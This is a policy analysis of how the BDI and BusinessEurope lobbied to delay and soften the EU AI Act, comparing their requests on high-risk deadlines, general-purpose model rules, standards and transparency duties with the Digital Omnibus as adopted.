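The BDI wanted the Act itself to "clearly exclude" fine-tuned models, subject to definitions and thresholds. The guidelines give its members most of the practical benefit of such an exclusion, since the Commission expects few current modifications to meet the one-third threshold. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The threshold is also only an indication of the Commission's underlying criterion, a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning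 that uses little computation can still cause such a change, because training on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training.

### The Code of Practice and the requests for more time

The GPAI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of measures that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. For companies that sign, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code, and it may count their doing so in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that do not sign must explain their own methods and can expect more requests for information. In the summary of its July 2025 paper, the BDI asked for a more "user oriented" Code with revised systemic-risk thresholds, although a voluntary code cannot change a threshold set in the Act.

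The same paper, published 18 days before the GPAI rules were due to start, asked the EU to postpone the dates for the rules and codes of practice by 24 months, to August 2027. BusinessEurope asked for less in its own July paper, requesting a "grace period" of unspecified length for implementing the Code. Because the Code was voluntary, a grace period would not have postponed the legal duties behind it. MLex's *EU digital rulebook needs to be simplified, trade association says* (2025) summarised the request on 17 July, alongside BusinessEurope's call for two more years for the high-risk rules.

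The duties began on schedule on 2 August 2025. For the first year, however, the Commission could not enforce them, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment in the Code as acting in good faith. BusinessEurope had requested something close to this, although the Act already included the enforcement gap. The BDI in effect asked for every model to get the August 2027 deadline that the Act already gave older ones. That would have exempted two more years of new releases, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

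On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In February 2026, when the duties had applied for half a year, the BDI did not repeat its request for a 24-month delay.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but left the GPAI rules in place, according to the law firm DLA Piper. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI models, sole responsibility for overseeing AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. One example is a chatbot from the company that trained its model.

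### The frontier AI debate of autumn 2026

Six weeks after enforcement began, debate turned to whether the most capable models needed tighter control. The head of Anthropic called for slower development and better control across the industry, and other AI executives agreed. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert statements from 14 September, researchers supported regulation and evaluation but warned that the risks, though real, were hard to measure. Later that month, Germany and many other states backed an international call for binding safety tests and independent checks (Ben, 2026, *KI unter Kontrolle*). Germany's TÜV inspection organisations, which could gain business from such checks, also wanted independent testing (*Frontier-KI*, manage it, 3 November).

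Schulzki-Haddouti (2026) wrote in *Wie KI-Kontrolle den europäischen Mittelstand treffen könnte* that European companies had different worries from those of the large AI developers. It is unclear whether the BDI or BusinessEurope changed its position on frontier models during the debate. The BDI called for faster reforms in November, according to Rhein-Zeitung, but a federation can want lighter rules for AI in factories and still support compulsory tests for the largest models. The BDI's demand for thresholds based on actual risk could be an argument for such tests, since regulators would need the test results to set the thresholds.

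## The campaign to postpone the Act and its result

Under the original Act, the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III would have started on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later. In July 2025 BusinessEurope and the BDI each asked the EU to postpone both dates by at least two years. The EU delayed the Annex III rules by 16 months and the Annex I rules by 12.

### The argument from missing standards

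The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Companies can prove compliance without harmonised standards, but doing so is slower, costlier and less certain. Without a standard, the maker of recruitment software, for example, has to decide for itself when its training data are "sufficiently representative", defend its method to a regulator and perhaps redo the work when the standard appears. Outside bodies that check products also lack agreed criteria until then.

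The standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to adopt them by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month the Annex III rules were due to start. In September 2025 the secretariat of the responsible committee told member states it expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). On that forecast, companies would have had almost no time to adopt even the first standards before the rules applied.

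The secretariat attributed the delay to the technical complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the fact that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Commission officials mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the public consultation on it went well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

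CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard supporting the Act at the end of July 2026. The standard covers a provider's quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Under the original timetable, the Annex III rules would have applied for ten weeks by then, so the federations were right in their central claim that the standards would not be ready in time.

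The BDI's figures are less solid. In February 2026 it wrote that companies would depend on "up to 35" harmonised standards and would typically need at least 12 months to implement even one. A fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also gives the number 35, but for all the documents the committee was developing, including technical reports, which do not give a product the legal presumption that it complies. The committee's own presentation named five foundational standards, plus others on matters such as datasets, bias and computer vision. A company whose product has no camera does not need a computer vision standard, and a company can work on several standards at once, so the number 35 is a poor guide to how long any one company needs.

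The 12-month figure has better support. Researchers interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They concluded that companies would have about six months to adopt the standards and needed at least 12, according to the OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025). The organisations had a reason to estimate high because they were estimating their own burden, but a year is not excessive for changing how a company designs and documents a product.

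By that measure, the new dates are tight. Companies have 13 to 14 months between the day the quality management standard took effect and the day the Annex III rules begin. For any standard arriving after 2 December 2026, they have less than 12 months.

### What the federations asked for in July 2025

BusinessEurope asked the EU to extend the deadlines for Annex I and Annex III "by at least 24 months". It put the request in a table row headed "Stop-the-clock", but it proposed such a mechanism only for the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. Its reasoning differed slightly from the BDI's. It said the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems, scheduled for February 2026, would leave companies six months to adapt.

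BusinessEurope cited energy companies as a further example. AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure is high-risk under Annex III, but the EU has no common list of such infrastructure. Member states had until July 2026 to identify their critical entities under another law. An energy company might have learned in July that it was a critical entity, and would then have had a month to work out which of its AI systems were high-risk and make them comply.

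In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the BDI asked for 24 more months for each annex and for transition periods linked to the availability of standards. For the EU's digital laws in general, it asked the Commission to postpone or ease implementation until 36 months after standards were available, for example through a "stop-the-clock" mechanism.

The two requests would have led to different dates. A 24-month extension would have moved the Annex III rules to August 2028. Starting them 36 months after the first harmonised standard took effect would have meant October 2029, or later if the rules had to wait for the whole set of standards.

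Tying the law to standards would also have given industry some influence over when the law began to apply, because companies help to write the standards. Researchers, consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations also sit on the committee, but the OECD's account of the interviews refers to an imbalance of participation and influence. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

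### From refusal to adoption

Governments were already discussing a delay before the two papers appeared. On 5 June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told ministers that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". At the same meeting a Czech deputy minister proposed a two-year delay for everything not yet in force. Spain's minister objected that the task was to synchronise clocks, not stop them, Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

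On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" covering certain duties for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The letter was separate from the federations' papers. The Commission declined at that stage to consider a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

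On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay after all, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The start of the high-risk rules would depend on when the Commission found that standards and other support were ready. The Annex III rules would begin six months after such a decision, and no later than December 2027. The Annex I rules would begin no later than August 2028.

Beyrer welcomed the wider package of digital proposals the same day. "It is about democratic responsiveness, not about yielding to external pressure," he said in BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025). He did not say whose pressure he meant, though criticism of the EU's digital rules had come from both the United States and Europe. He thought the Commission was responding to the demands of European business owners, who are a legitimate constituency but only one of those affected. The later votes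 by the Parliament and the member states are a stronger democratic justification for the delay.

In February 2026 the BDI called the proposal insufficient. It still wanted 24 months, and it asked the EU to take the new dates out of the Omnibus and pass them in a separate fast-track law, because it feared that the ordinary procedure would not finish before August. It also asked for fixed dates, since the Commission could trigger the flexible ones on its own, which would make planning harder. Seven months earlier it had wanted the timetable linked to standards, which also makes the date uncertain. The two positions can be reconciled, because a company can plan around an unknown starting date if it has 36 months' notice, but not if it has only six. In March, *Digital Fitness Check* repeated the request for 24 months and a separate law.

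Other industry groups wanted much the same. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (12 March 2026) called for a standalone postponement of unspecified length. It cited a precedent from 2025, when the Commission proposed a delay to sustainability reporting rules in February and the Parliament approved it on 3 April. The 48 signatories included the BDI and its members Bitkom and ZVEI. BusinessEurope did not sign, but some of its national members did, including the Swedish and Finnish federations.

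The statement came only a day before the Council adopted its negotiating position, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on 18 March, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The delay stayed in the Omnibus.

Keeping the postponement in the bill gave the negotiators a deadline. Without a deal by summer, the high-risk rules would start in August as planned, whether or not the standards were ready. Companies that wanted more time therefore had a reason to accept weaker changes elsewhere in the bill. Lösch seems to have had this in mind when he said in a BDI statement before the deal that longer transition periods "must not be turned into a political pressure tool". He also asked for AI in machinery to be left out of the Act.

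Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April but could not settle what to do about Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Industry's main demand on substance thus delayed the postponement that industry also wanted. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, which the Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started, so the BDI's fear that the ordinary procedure would take too long nearly came true.

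### Requests and results

The dates in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compare with the federations' requests as follows:

| Subject | Original date | Request | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 or later (both federations) | 2 December 2027: 16 of 24 months |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 or later (both) | 2 August 2028: 12 of 24 months |
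| Fixed dates | Already fixed | Keep them fixed (BDI, 2026) | Yes |
| Separate fast-track law | None | Yes (BDI, 2026) | No |
| Fines for breaking high-risk rules | When the duties begin | 24-month deferral (BDI, 2026) | No separate deferral |
| Marking of AI-generated content, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 | August 2027, for new systems too (BDI, 2026) | 2 December 2026, only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
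| Disclosure by deployers, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | August 2027 (BDI, 2026) | No delay |

The legislators did not postpone the fines, but this matters little because an authority cannot fine a company for breaching a duty that does not yet apply. They did lower the maximum fines for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business.

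The BDI did worse on Article 50, which sets transparency duties. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. The BDI argued that the code of practice on these duties would be ready only in May or June 2026, weeks before the duties began. The Commission had proposed giving providers of systems already on the market six extra months to start marking output. The BDI asked for 12 months, but the legislators cut the period to four.

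The BDI also objected to the cut-off date, under which an image generator launched on 1 August 2026 had four months to add its marks and one launched on 3 August had none. The BDI's argument on behalf of deployers was weaker. It said they might have to disclose AI content before the technical marks were available, but a company that makes a deepfake knows it has done so and can label it without a machine-readable mark.

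### Objections to the delay

A postponement leaves people without the Act's protections for longer. Someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027 cannot rely on the Act's requirement that providers test their data for bias, although the GDPR and anti-discrimination law still apply. Dozens of organisations, including European Digital Rights and the Polish Panoptykon Foundation, signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, headed "Safeguard the AI Act". EPRS noted concerns that simplification might weaken fundamental rights and upset the fragile balance the legislators had struck in the Act.

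The Act's treatment of older systems strengthens this objection. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The legislators explained in a recital that this covers every later unit of the same type and model if one unit was lawfully on the market in time. A company could therefore start selling a hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so the exemption may often be short, but each month of delay lets more systems qualify for it. The BDI had asked for the explanation to be put in the binding text, but the legislators left it in the recital.

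Another complaint concerns legal certainty, which the federations said they wanted. Virkkunen said in June 2025 that talk of a delay had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to prepare. Kai Zenner, who worked for the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that his side had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short, but he thought the worst outcome now would be for the EU to seem ready to abandon its plans at the first opposition. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 also gained less from the delay than those that had waited.

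Raposo, who wanted lighter high-risk rules, also criticises the postponement, writing that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". In her view, companies will face much the same problem in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026.

Industry responds that rules cannot protect people if nobody knows how to follow them. The BDI said that the new dates brought "a greater degree of realism" and gave companies certainty for planning. It had also written in July 2025 that simplification must not come from reducing people's rights. The legislators accepted the practical argument, writing in the recitals that late standards and late national authorities would raise costs so much that keeping the original date was not justified. This is a good reason for some delay in duties that depend on technical standards, but a weaker one for delaying the duties of deployers, such as assigning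 competent people to oversee a system, because a company can do much of that without a standard.

### How far the federations caused the delay

The order of events suggests that some delay was likely even without the federations' July papers. By then the standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025, the Commission had moved the deadline to the month the rules would start, and Virkkunen had publicly raised the possibility of postponement. The legislators' stated reasons match the federations' arguments, but everyone involved could see that the standards were late.

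Many other groups asked for similar things, so each can plausibly claim credit for the result. DIGITALEUROPE already wanted a 48-month transition in October 2023, before the Act was final (DIGITALEUROPE, 2023). Its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) claimed that the group had led industry's calls for simplification since early 2025. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) said that the Commission's proposal included many of the Forum's suggestions.

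The most useful evidence comes from the requests on which the lobbies differed. The Commission's proposal already contained December 2027 and August 2028 as outer limits, and the legislators turned these into fixed dates. After November 2025, the BDI's campaign for a 24-month delay therefore gained no time beyond what the Commission had been prepared to allow. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (January 2026), the financial markets association AFME had asked for a fixed delay to December 2027, which the legislators adopted for Annex III.

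The BDI got its fixed dates, but it can hardly claim sole credit for them. Governments were already commenting on a Council draft with fixed deadlines in the last week of February, within days of the BDI's paper, and Denmark supported it (Council of the EU, 2026). Germany had submitted its own position paper on 23 October 2025, four weeks before the Commission's proposal. If the BDI shaped the delay, the German government is a likely route, and comparing Germany's paper with the BDI's would test this better than relying on either's public statements.

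After the May deal, the BDI wrote that some changes "directly reflect input from industrial stakeholders". It was referring to the high-risk definition, the fit with product law and conformity assessment, and did not say the same about the changes to the Act's dates.

The BDI's influence is easier to see in the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, which gave its opinion on the Omnibus on 18 March 2026. The rapporteur who drafted it was Heiko Willems, a German whom the committee describes as a member of its Employers' Group, without mentioning a post at the BDI. In the EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, Willems proposed a "corporate privilege" for AI used within a company group, an idea the BDI had put forward in July 2025. He justified it in the BDI's own words, writing that the Act's protections are "mostly designed to address risks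 associated with public and consumer-facing services". The European Commission (2026) welcomed the committee's support for the aims of the Omnibus, but the legislators did not adopt the privilege. On timing, Willems asked only for a quick conclusion before August.
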